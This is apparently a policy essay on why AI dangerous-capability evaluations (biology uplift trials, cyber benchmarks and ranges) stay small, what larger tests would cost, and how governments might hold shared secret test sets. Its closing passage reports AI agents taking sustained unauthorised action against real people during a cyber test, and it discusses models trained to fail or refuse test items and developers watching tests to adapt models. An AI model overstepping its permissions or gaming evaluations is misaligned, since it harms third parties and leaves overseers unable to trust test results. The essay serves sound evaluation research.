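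Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly a 3.4-fold gain on the scale Vaccaro and colleagues use. At a 5 percent baseline, the interval corresponds to gains of about 2.4-fold to 5.3-fold. The study therefore rules out a gain of only twofold in novices' accuracy on these questions, but narrowly fails to rule out a fivefold gain.

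But ten people supplied most of the answers. Asking each of them another 20 questions would show more precisely how much models help those ten, but would reveal little about how much models help other novices. The same limit applies when a model answers one question repeatedly.

The study also had weaknesses that the overall figure doesn't show. About 15 people attempted a long virology design task, and those with models scored slightly lower on average than those without (0.534 against 0.582). The researchers had given everyone the most useful published paper, which probably removed much of the models' advantage. Even without that problem, a comparison with seven or eight people per group has 80 percent power only for differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss a substantial gain.

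The two trials used models of about the same age but had very different results. The difference in tasks probably explains most of this, since answering a difficult question is very different from keeping cells alive for weeks. But neither trial shows what someone skilled at using models could do. In the Scale AI study, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the participants given models never uploaded an image, though the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. A larger trial would measure more precisely how much models help the average novice of 2025, who may be much worse at using them than a determined attacker.

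### Developers' own trials

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI and Meta had reported trials of earlier models. Anthropic's participants, in groups of 8 to 10, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, which Anthropic uses as the baseline because it is the easiest alternative to get. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

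Vaccaro and colleagues report that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the internet group, a statistically significant gain. People with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high, but that gain was not significant. A trial of this size can therefore detect a very large improvement but may miss a model that raises scores by 70 percent. With ten people per group, a comparison of average scores has 80 percent power only for differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

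Grading each plan on a scale gets more information from a small number of participants. If the trial had recorded only success or failure, and the model had raised the success rate from 5 to 25 percent, groups of ten would have produced a significant result only about one time in twenty.

Anthropic ran two more trials for its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, this time with PhD-level biologists. In one, participants had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures and did significantly better than the 6 people with only the internet.

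Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. Twelve people were enough to show that the typical participant did not reach that level, because even the best of the 12 protocols contained two critical failures. If half of all such biologists could score below 1.8 with the model's help, the chance of all 12 scoring above it would be 1 in 4,096.

However, an average is a poor guide to how an exceptional participant would perform, and one exceptional attacker may be enough to cause harm. None of the 12 participants produced a protocol free of critical failures. By the formula for zero successes, that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 22 percent among biologists with this training.

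Comparing models was also difficult. People with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, worse than the 5.6 in an earlier group with the older Claude Opus 4.5. But the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with only ten people in each group, chance could also explain much of the difference.

In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders had judged it both credible and substantially improved by the model, but none qualified. If one person in twenty could produce such a plan, there would still be about a 60 percent chance that none of the ten participants did. The upper confidence bound for zero out of ten is 26 percent. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so it measures what people can do with the model and not how much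 the model adds.

OpenAI's January 2024 study divided 100 experts and students into four groups of 25 and found an average gain of about 15 percent, which was not statistically significant. Groups of that size have 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, so the study would probably have missed a gain half that large. RAND's 2024 study of attack planning compared only 15 teams, with four to six in each condition. The sample size is the number of teams because team members work together.

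Meta put 62 of its staff through a cybersecurity challenge with and without a model and reported no significant difference, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no published data behind that statement. A sample of 62 might be enough to rule out a large gain, but people outside Meta can't tell without the success rates or a confidence interval.

### Why trials stay small

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift trials in biology and other fields. The median trial had 110 participants, and only three of the 16 had more than 1,000. A 110-person trial split evenly into two groups has about an 85 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 25 percent, and about a one in six chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent.

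One reason is that researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins, and the closest stand-ins are often the hardest to hire. One practitioner wanted to study lawyers but used law students because lawyers' time cost too much. For an upper capability threshold like Anthropic's CB-2, the relevant participants are teams of experts, and there may not be enough suitable teams for a trial with 80 per group, whatever the budget.

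Laboratory space is harder to expand than a recruitment budget. Detecting a doubling from a 5 percent baseline with 95 percent power takes about 1,440 people. At the scale of Active Site's trial, that would mean ten eight-week rounds, or more than a year and a half of continuous work. Novices in a laboratory also need constant supervision. Active Site had to give everyone safety training, and two coordinators collected the samples so that the judges would not know which group each sample came from.

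An ethics board had to approve the protocol and every amendment. A separate advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered whether publishing the results could do harm. These reviews take time regardless of the number of participants, which is an argument for making each trial large.

Going by METR's account, human uplift trials seem to be limited less by money than by a shortage of people who can run them. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, within the range of what the leading biology question sets cost, and describes most of it as fixed. The trial took a team of four more than a year.

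Dropout reduces a trial's power. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Counting them this way is honest, but it lowers the success rate in both groups. With the same 16 percent dropout rate, a trial designed to detect a rise from 5 to 25 percent would have to detect a rise from 4.2 to 21 percent, which would require about 99 people per group instead of 80.

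Secret use of AI by the control group does more damage. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating than in a drug trial, where people can't easily get the drug elsewhere. Suppose one in ten members of the control group uses a model and gets the full benefit. The control group's success rate rises from 5 to 7 percent, so the fivefold gain looks like a 3.6-fold gain. The trial then needs about 105 people per group to detect the gain, and would still understate it. Active Site blocked AI tools on the laptops it lent out, and only 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional use.

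### Models that change during the trial

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to METR. The researchers gave participants the new models from the three companies as they appeared, so the result applies to a changing set of tools. They published the result in February 2026, six months after the last session. Researchers cannot always keep the tools fixed. A practitioner in Paskov and colleagues' study noticed that, after an unannounced update, a public model began refusing requests it had previously answered. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers access to an unchanged version.

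A rule requiring a larger trial before every release would lengthen the delay unless developers waited for the results. METR's essay proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quicker automated tests for each release in between. The trials would show whether the automated tests accurately predict what people can do. This works only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the developer can still tighten the safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

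Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more formal version, a regression that predicts a new model's uplift ratio from its benchmark scores. Researchers would then run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted ratio crossed a limit. This would need far fewer participants, but there is little data to fit the regression to so far. Their survey contains nine measured ratios, from trials with different tasks, participants and grading. A regression with several benchmarks as inputs could fit those nine points closely and still predict new results badly.

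### Do descriptive studies need statistical power?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure, five with a model and five without. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without. The completion rate was therefore three times as high with the model, but by a standard approximation the 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from about 0.45 to 20. The pilot rules out almost no effect size that would matter to a regulator. The Los Alamos researchers do not claim otherwise, and their paper questions the need for power calculations in descriptive studies.

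They argue that formal hypothesis tests are the wrong aim for this kind of study because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, success is too hard to define, and regulators are not yet using the results for a simple decision to release a model or hold it back. They think a better study would record in detail where people go wrong and how the model affects them. Through such observations, the team learned that an earlier version of the model repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. This suggests that refusing to give instructions for specific equipment might be an effective safeguard.

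Such observations can show how a model affects people, but they cannot support a rule-out claim. Companies use capability thresholds in release decisions, and a claim that a model gives little help is a claim about the size of an effect, whatever the researchers call their method. The differences between people are also a reason to recruit more participants, because a group of five could easily include nobody with the temperament to get exceptional results from a model. The Los Alamos researchers accept part of this, writing that the lack of an optimal sample size does not make smaller studies sufficient.

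They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete unaided, because a task that most of the control group can do leaves little room for improvement. This works well if the model might make a large absolute difference. Detecting a rise from zero to 25 percent with 95 percent power takes only about 43 people per group. But on a harder task, where the worrying effect might be a rise from 1 to 5 percent, the trial would need 470 people per group.

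Their rule of thumb for sample size is to make the treatment group about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. An attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure would make about 100 attempts on average, so the study should have at least 100 people using the model. This is meant to catch successes that occur about 1 percent of the time, but with 100 people there would still be a 37 percent chance of observing none. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 299 people in the treatment group alone, almost twice as many as Active Site recruited for its whole trial.

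## Why are expert-written biological and cyber tests so small?

Specialists can spend tens of hours on a single item, so adding items to a test of the model itself is slow, even though a question, unlike a participant in a human uplift trial, needs no laboratory bench or safety training. Two well-known cyber tests have only 40 items each, and in the first half of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had only two simulated networks for testing long attacks.

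### From threat model to finished item

Before an evaluator can test whether a model could help a novice rescue a failing laboratory procedure, someone must decide which procedures matter to an attacker and where a novice would get stuck. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls this risk modelling and warns that it often requires highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might take them.

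An expert then writes the item, a process that *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes for ordinary research biology. For troubleshooting questions, a specialist takes a real laboratory protocol and plants an error, such as a wrong incubation temperature, which must cause an unambiguous failure. The specialist describes the failed result and asks what went wrong. The model may name only one error, since models otherwise tend to suggest several changes at once.

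Other people also have to check each question. Each LABBench2 question about scientific papers went through several rounds of review by contractors and in-house experts, who confirmed that the answer was right and that the question contained enough information to find it. Checking a question can take as long as writing it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifying each task in another cyber test, CVE-Bench, took 5 to 24 hours. Review also reduces the number of tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts rejected 26 percent of the tasks that had passed three earlier rounds of filtering.

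Evaluators need human results on the same items to interpret a model's score. AISI has timed human experts on over a third of its short cyber tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The longest of these tasks takes an expert about 12 hours, so timing three people on it would take about 36 hours of expert work.

Open-ended answers also need a grader. AISI's long-form biology tasks ask a model to give a user instructions for scientific work. AISI designed them because short questions mainly test knowledge, and human uplift trials are too slow and expensive to run at scale. Experts write the guidance that automatic graders apply. Experts also have to score a sample of the answers so that AISI can calibrate the graders.

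A biological question needs one more check, because the question or its answer might help an attacker. The Virology Capabilities Test is long for a specialist test. It has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image, and leaves out hazardous material, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Why some cyber tests have over a thousand items

Google's OSS-Fuzz service feeds random inputs into open-source programs until something crashes. It has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. For each one, it saves the input that caused the crash and later checks whether the developers' repair worked. Each record therefore contains a problem, a solution and a way to grade other solutions. An agent succeeds if its own input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

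*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turned these records into 1,507 tasks from 188 programs, so no expert had to invent a vulnerability or write an answer. A model wrote the task descriptions from developers' notes and discarded notes that were too vague. People checked 300 of the results and measured the filter's precision at 96 percent.

BountyBench also starts from existing records, public reports of bugs that companies had paid outsiders to find, but it has only 40 of them. The reports often skip steps. Zhang, Ji and colleagues had to install each system, fill its databases, write a working attack, write or check a repair, and add tests to confirm that the system still ran properly. They estimate that each system or task took up to tens of hours to add. CyberGym's tasks took less work because its records include a solution a computer can run.

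*Cybench* (2024) has 40 tasks from capture-the-flag hacking competitions, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The tasks come with a simple grading method and, as AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem pointed out in a talk, a free human baseline from the people who competed.

Simulated networks, called cyber ranges, are at the other extreme. In that talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that a realistic range needs several operating systems, firewalls, monitoring tools and a consistent trail of clues, such as a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network works. Most of the people who can build a range are busy defending real networks. In SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the security firm for designing and building its ranges.

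Much of the work of building these tests goes into parts that are not scored. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has eight ranges with 156 machines, 113 of them decoys outside the intended attack. Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, worked on the ranges and on a companion set of 110 website vulnerabilities.

| Test | Size | Source of the items |
|---|---|---|
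| Virology Capabilities Test | 279 questions | Practical virology, without hazardous material |
| LABBench2 | 1,912 tasks | Expert-written questions, plus many variants |
| Cybench | 40 tasks | Hacking competitions |
| BountyBench | 40 vulnerabilities | Paid bug reports, rebuilt by hand |
| CyberGym | 1,507 vulnerabilities | OSS-Fuzz records |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 vulnerabilities | OSS-Fuzz records, with agents doing much of the preparation |
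| AgentCyberRange | 8 networks and 110 website vulnerabilities | Experts |
| AISI's ranges | 2 networks | Experts |

The large sets are also narrow. CyberGym covers memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, and its tasks do not require an agent to move through a network. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes a harder set, ExploitGym, whose 898 items require an agent to turn a known crash into a working attack. Each item covers only a single break-in, so a regulator who wanted evidence about long attacks could not use a thousand such items in place of eight ranges.

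However, if a model completed none of the eight ranges, its true success rate on such networks could still be as high as 31 percent, according to the formula for zero successes. With two ranges, the bound is 78 percent.

The size of a range test also depends on what counts as an item. In their comparison of cyber tests, Liu and colleagues list AgentCyberRange as 266 items, the number of website vulnerabilities plus machines, including decoys. They list one of AISI's ranges as 32 items because the attack has 32 steps. A rule requiring 150 items would have to specify whether a machine or a step counts as one.

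### What would 150 or 620 items cost?

The 40-question laboratory test would need about 150 independent items to clear a model 10 percentage points below the threshold, and about 620 for a model 5 points below. If each item takes 20 hours of specialist work, which fits the hours reported for BountyBench and CVE-Bench, and specialists cost $100 an hour, an item costs $2,000. The hourly rate is only an assumption, and the cost per item scales in proportion to it.

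METR's comparison of leading biology question sets with the $1.9 million Active Site trial suggests a higher price. If a set as long as the Virology Capabilities Test cost that much, each question would cost about $6,800.

Running the test is a separate expense. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average of about $10 per run for agents allowed up to 50 million tokens. The table assumes five runs per item, the number AISI typically uses.

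| Items | Specialist hours | Writing, at $2,000 per item | Writing, at $6,800 per item | Running one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 800 | $80,000 | $272,000 | $2,000 |
| 150 | 3,000 | $300,000 | $1.0 million | $7,500 |
| 620 | 12,400 | $1.24 million | $4.2 million | $31,000 |

At the lower price, expanding a 40-item test to 150 items adds $220,000, and expanding it to 620 adds $1.16 million. Writing would cost about a third more if reviewers rejected a quarter of finished drafts, as they did for CyberGym-E2E, and the 20 hours did not already allow for this. Keeping extra items for tuning prompts could multiply the writing cost several times.

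These are large sums for a university laboratory but probably not for a leading AI company, and a public body could spread the cost over several developers. Time is a tighter constraint than money, since six specialists working full time would need a little over three months to write 150 items and about 14 months to write 620.

At $10 a run and five runs per item, an evaluator would have to test 40 models before running the items cost as much as writing them at $2,000 each. For sets built from records, running the items costs more than creating them. Five runs of all 1,507 CyberGym tasks would cost about $75,000 per model at the same price per run. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, a policy article that separates the cost of developing a test from the cost of running it, ranks CyberGym as the most expensive of three cyber tests, with BountyBench second.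 It also says CyberGym has the strongest statistical guarantees because of its size.

Some runs cost far more than the average. AISI's most expensive run cost just under $60, and a few challenges from the testing company Irregular cost nearly $100 per run. An evaluator could save money by stopping agents earlier, but agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026), uses the higher limit for 71 capture-the-flag tasks and allows 100 million tokens on a cyber range. A rule that set only a minimum number of items would give developers a reason to cut these limits to pay for more items, and the larger test would then miss abilities that the smaller one had detected.

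### Keeping items secret

Once a test is public, its answers can end up in a model's training data. Ghanem said that solutions to public hacking challenges are effectively leaked already, because competitors like to publish how they won. Test makers try to reduce this risk by using recent or unpublished material. In BountyBench, 85 percent of the bugs became public in 2024 or 2025, and some of the LABBench2 protocols have never been published. However, when Wang, Shi and colleagues added 139 recent vulnerabilities to CyberGym, they found no strong sign that models had done better on the older ones by remembering them.

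Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, so leakage is more likely to cause a false alarm than a false negative. A low score on a leaked test is still fairly good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, unless the developer has trained it to fail or refuse those particular items. A high score is harder to interpret, and a developer who wanted to avoid new safeguards could blame it on memorisation.

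The risk of spreading hazardous knowledge is a stronger reason for secrecy, and it applies mainly to biology and chemistry. A question about a common laboratory error reveals little, but a few hundred questions about the hardest steps in making a weapon, with expert answers, would be close to a manual. The grading guidance would be especially useful to an attacker because it specifies what a good answer must contain.

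Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can write and check the items. If the threat model draws on classified information, the writers, the reviewers and anyone who attempts the items for a baseline need security clearance as well as years of laboratory experience. In 2026, the US government gave federal agencies until August 1 to set up a classified benchmarking process for cyber tests, as Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

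Outsiders cannot find mistakes in a test they are not allowed to see. Zhang, Ji and colleagues mention earlier public hacking tasks that were broken and impossible to solve. Suppose 4 of the 40 laboratory questions have wrong answers in the key. A model that can solve half of such questions could then score on only 36 of them. The chance that it gets 14 or fewer, and so passes as safe, rises from 4 percent to about 12 percent.

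McCaslin and colleagues offer a partial remedy in their reporting standard by asking developers to describe their quality control and, if people graded the answers, how well the graders agreed. Readers can check these details without seeing the questions, but only someone with access can judge whether the questions reflect what an attacker needs to know.

### How quickly tests go out of date

No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

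Based on that record, a team of six that started writing 620 hard items in April 2025 would not have finished by the time models were solving most items of that kind.

Ruling out a dangerous capability requires a test that a safe model would fail. When models solve nearly everything, adding items of the same difficulty only gives a more precise estimate of their high success rate. The shortage is therefore worst among the hardest items. AISI has only six short-suite tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps that low limit partly because success rates without it are too high to measure how much more the models could do. Even if a future model failed all six tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be as high as 39 percent.

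Public tests seem to have become outdated even faster. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and that by late 2025 it considered them "totally saturated". He was selling a competing service, but RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also found signs that capture-the-flag tests were nearing their ceiling, and suggested that ranges without active defenders might soon follow.

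Models still have some room to improve on the newer cyber ranges. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, the best system Liu and colleagues tested, averaged 31.7 percent on AgentCyberRange's network tasks. But the best result over three attempts was already 43.9 percent, and stronger models have come out since.

Biology tests are also becoming outdated. Models had neared the ceiling on parts of LAB-Bench, a 2024 test of practical research skills, so Laurent and colleagues replaced it with LABBench2. They removed multiple-choice answers and made models find information in whole papers or files. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new version. OpenAI had earlier made one part of LAB-Bench harder by turning its multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. This takes much less work than writing new questions, but it can be done only once for each set of questions.

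Human experts are also becoming less useful for judging models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. The questions that Mythos 5.1 still gets wrong on the Virology Capabilities Test could be very hard or could have incorrect reference answers, and fewer and fewer specialists can tell which.

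### Cheaper items

AI models can now do much of the work of building these tests. For CyberGym-E2E, coding agents worked out how to build each program and run its existing tests, and experts checked the results. This process first produced 615 tasks, and continuing it raised the total to 920. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) used language models to design attacks for a Singaporean military exercise with 46 machines. They report that the attacks were comparable to ones written by people and that developing a scenario took days instead of months.

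Having an AI model write cyber test items works because a computer can check whether an attack succeeds. An item is relevant if the vulnerability is real and the attack runs, whoever designed it. It is less certain that the items would be independent, because a single model asked for 600 attacks might reuse a few techniques. Evaluators would need pilot results to find out. The model may also produce more problems that similar models can solve, which would make the test too easy.

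Answers in biology can seldom be checked quickly. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* proposes prediction tasks, in which the model forecasts the result of an experiment and is graded against the real result. Living systems could supply an almost endless number of these tasks, and nobody would have to know the answers in advance. But someone would have to run the experiments or find unpublished results. The method also does not suit new ideas or research plans, which are a large part of what a world-leading weapons specialist would contribute, because their value may not be clear for years.

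Variants of one template are the cheapest items to produce. LABBench2 includes 400 questions about DNA and other biological sequences, made from 20 templates with 20 versions each. If the versions are as alike as those in Qiu's school mathematics problems, the 400 questions provide only as much information as about 27 independent items. Another 603 tasks are three versions each of 201 questions about figures and tables. More than half of the 1,912 tasks are thus variants of other tasks in the set. The figure and table versions show whether a model can still answer when it has to locate the figure itself, but neither kind of variant widens the range of biology tested.

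Variants can also make items less realistic. Ghanem warned that it is hard for software that assembles ranges from standard parts to produce a consistent story across the network, so an agent may never need to connect a clue on one machine with a weakness on another. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so testing it on twenty versions of one type of break-in would reveal little about how it performs on other types.

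Harmless stand-in tasks avoid much of the secrecy problem. An expert without clearance can write a question about growing a safe virus, and outside scientists can check it. Ten different safe procedures can be as independent as ten dangerous ones, so stand-ins need not reduce the effective sample size. But they may not be relevant enough to the real danger. If a dangerous procedure has an unusual step that the safe version lacks, adding more stand-in questions won't test that step. AISI's *Early lessons* says that testers must sometimes use such proxies, but that they should work with specialists to gather evidence that the proxy tracks the real danger.

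Stand-ins and simplified tasks provide the strongest evidence when a model fails them. The proportionality article cites HonestCyberEval, a low-cost test that shows the model which lines of code contain the planted vulnerability. A model that cannot exploit a flaw with this help is unlikely to find and exploit one alone, but a success shows little. The article suggests starting with such tests and requiring BountyBench or CyberGym only when the result is unclear or worrying. That would spare developers of weaker models most of the expense, but the strongest models would pass the easy tests and still need the items that take experts longest to write.

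## Could governments hold shared test sets?

If five developers each built their own 620-item test, specialists would have to write 3,100 items, many of them about the same few dangerous tasks. A government could instead pay for one set, which a public body would commission, keep secret and run on every developer's new models. The body would report only the results needed for safety decisions, such as the upper confidence bound on a model's success rate. Because it would also choose the number of items, a developer could not keep the test short for its own benefit.

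Several governments have built parts of a system like this, but none has publicly described one that covers biological and chemical weapons and every leading developer.

### Spreading the cost

Writing 620 items costs $1.24 million at $2,000 each, the lower of the two prices estimated earlier. Running them on one model costs $31,000. The table shows the cost per model, including the run, if the items stay useful long enough for each developer to test three models.

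| Developers sharing the set | Models tested | Cost per model, at $2,000 per item | Cost per model, at $6,800 per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $444,000 | $1.44 million |
| 5 | 15 | $114,000 | $312,000 |
| 10 | 30 | $72,000 | $172,000 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few developers, since each model still needs its own run.

Developers could also use the saving to make the test more precise by adding items. Five developers that would each have spent $300,000 on 150 items could together pay for 750. A 150-item test can usually show that a model is below a 50 percent threshold if its true success rate is 10 percentage points lower. With 750 independent items, the test could do the same for a model only about 4.5 points below. The developers would not need to agree on a threshold, because each could apply its own to the same items.

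Whether a government can afford this depends on which government it is. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Writing 620 items would take 12 to 42 percent of CAISI's annual budget, but only about 2 to 5 percent of AISI's. (The US government recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

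The nearest American example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the field, experts prepared the questions, and Scale has run them on about 30 models. If each question cost $2,000 to write, writing them all would cost about $40,000 per model tested. The best models answered about 67 percent correctly. With 600 independent questions, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, compared with 15 for a 40-question test.

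The answers to DualChem's questions have both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale avoided openly harmful requests. A DualChem score therefore doesn't directly measure whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon. Scale is also an awkward choice to hold a shared test, because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of the company in 2025.

### What governments run now

AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023. It tests models from several developers on its own hacking tasks and simulated networks, so in cybersecurity it already has something close to a shared test set. Its access to models depends largely on agreements with developers. The British government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, and AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

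CAISI has similar agreements. They provide access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and permission to break the terms of service while looking for weaknesses, according to a March presentation (NIST, 2026). In May, the Commerce Department announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Under separate research agreements, CAISI can use private tests from groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio and share improved versions of them, so a shared set could start from existing material.

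CAISI's work on Chinese models shows why a government might want its own tests. In an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI chose all its tests before seeing any results. The developer had reported scores competitive with leading American models, but the model did worse on some tests missing from the developer's report, including a held-out software test called PortBench. According to NIST, an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek models used 19 tests, including private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. The number of tests is a poor guide to how many items each contained.

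Much less information is available about classified testing. CAISI chairs a task force on national security risks whose members include the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI's presentation lists cyber, chemical and biological abilities as subjects for national security testing. Models have been tested separately for nuclear risks. Anthropic has reported that the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency began assessing Anthropic's models in 2024. No item counts for the classified nuclear or biological tests appear to be public.

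In June 2026, the presidential order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) set up a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, so a developer can decline. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration still had not published the framework for these voluntary tests.

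Governments have also tested models together. In 2025, members of the International Network tried out tests of AI agents to improve testing methods. Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity. More recently, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed leading American models. These exercises show that institutes can agree on a method and share results, but sharing a permanent bank of secret test items would require much more trust.

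### The EU can demand access

EU regulators do not need a developer's consent to test a model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can request access to the model and fine a developer that refuses.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the computers that host it, along with every level of access the developer gives its own staff. The Commission may also specify a minimum speed, which matters because a slow connection could make a long agent test impractical. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings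 Implementing Act*.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the testing. When choosing them, it must consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and developers can object to an expert they consider unsuitable. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That money must also cover several other risks, but it could pay for a few hundred items at the prices in the table.

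Under Article 92, the AI Office needs a reason to investigate a particular model and must first consult the board of national representatives. The article was not designed for routine tests of every release. To run a shared test set on all new models, the Office would probably need developers to agree to regular testing, with Article 92 as the alternative if they refused.

The public might also learn little from shared tests. In April, Uuk objected in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) that the draft did not require the Commission to publish results, and proposed redacted summaries. Uuk also asked that the regulation explicitly provide access to models without their safeguards. A shared test needs this access because refusals would hide which questions the model could answer.

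### A working model with harmless subjects

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, already works much like a shared test set. Organisations give NIST data that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them all on the same data with the same scoring. The three initial tasks that NIST (2026) announced involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none of them is a dangerous-capability test.

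A government can keep test items secret and still publish how many there are. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials for the quantum task, 3,000 for public safety and 10,000 for genomics. If the 10,000 genomics trials are independent items, the margin of error on a model's error rate is at most about 1 percentage point. Tests this long are feasible where the images already exist or instruments can produce more. At $2,000 each, 10,000 expert-written weapons questions would cost a government $20 million.

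AITE is still small. In its road map, NIST (2026) reports results from a single model at launch and plans to expand in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets or fields. The early phases will show whether NIST can handle outside data and models smoothly, but not whether developers would accept a test that might delay a release, since a poor score on quantum images wouldn't delay one.

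A version for weapons would also need tighter security and less publicity. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* states that NIST protects AITE's data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category below classified information. NIST also publishes a leaderboard with each model's score and uncertainty. If models were publicly ranked by their ability to help with chemical weapons, an attacker would know which one to use. The public body could instead publish the number of test items and the width of the score's uncertainty interval, and give the score only to the developer and the regulator.

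### Who has to show their secret first?

A shared test usually requires either the public body or the developer to share something secret. If the public body sends its test items to the developer's computers, the developer could record them. If the developer sends the model to the public body, someone could steal the weights, which may have cost billions of dollars to produce and would be dangerous if misused.

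To keep tests confidential, developers have mostly signed contracts and promised not to log the questions. Article 2(3) of the EU regulation lets the Commission legally require a developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. Uuk supported this power because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model to them.

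Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is obeying a logging ban. A forgotten debugging tool might also copy the questions accidentally. The Commission could inspect the hosting computers, but it would need engineers who understood them nearly as well as the developer's own staff.

Switching off the developer's logs could also be unsafe. During a routine cyber test, AISI found AI agents taking sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If the developer can't watch a test like that, the public body has to keep its own logs and have staff ready to stop the agent.

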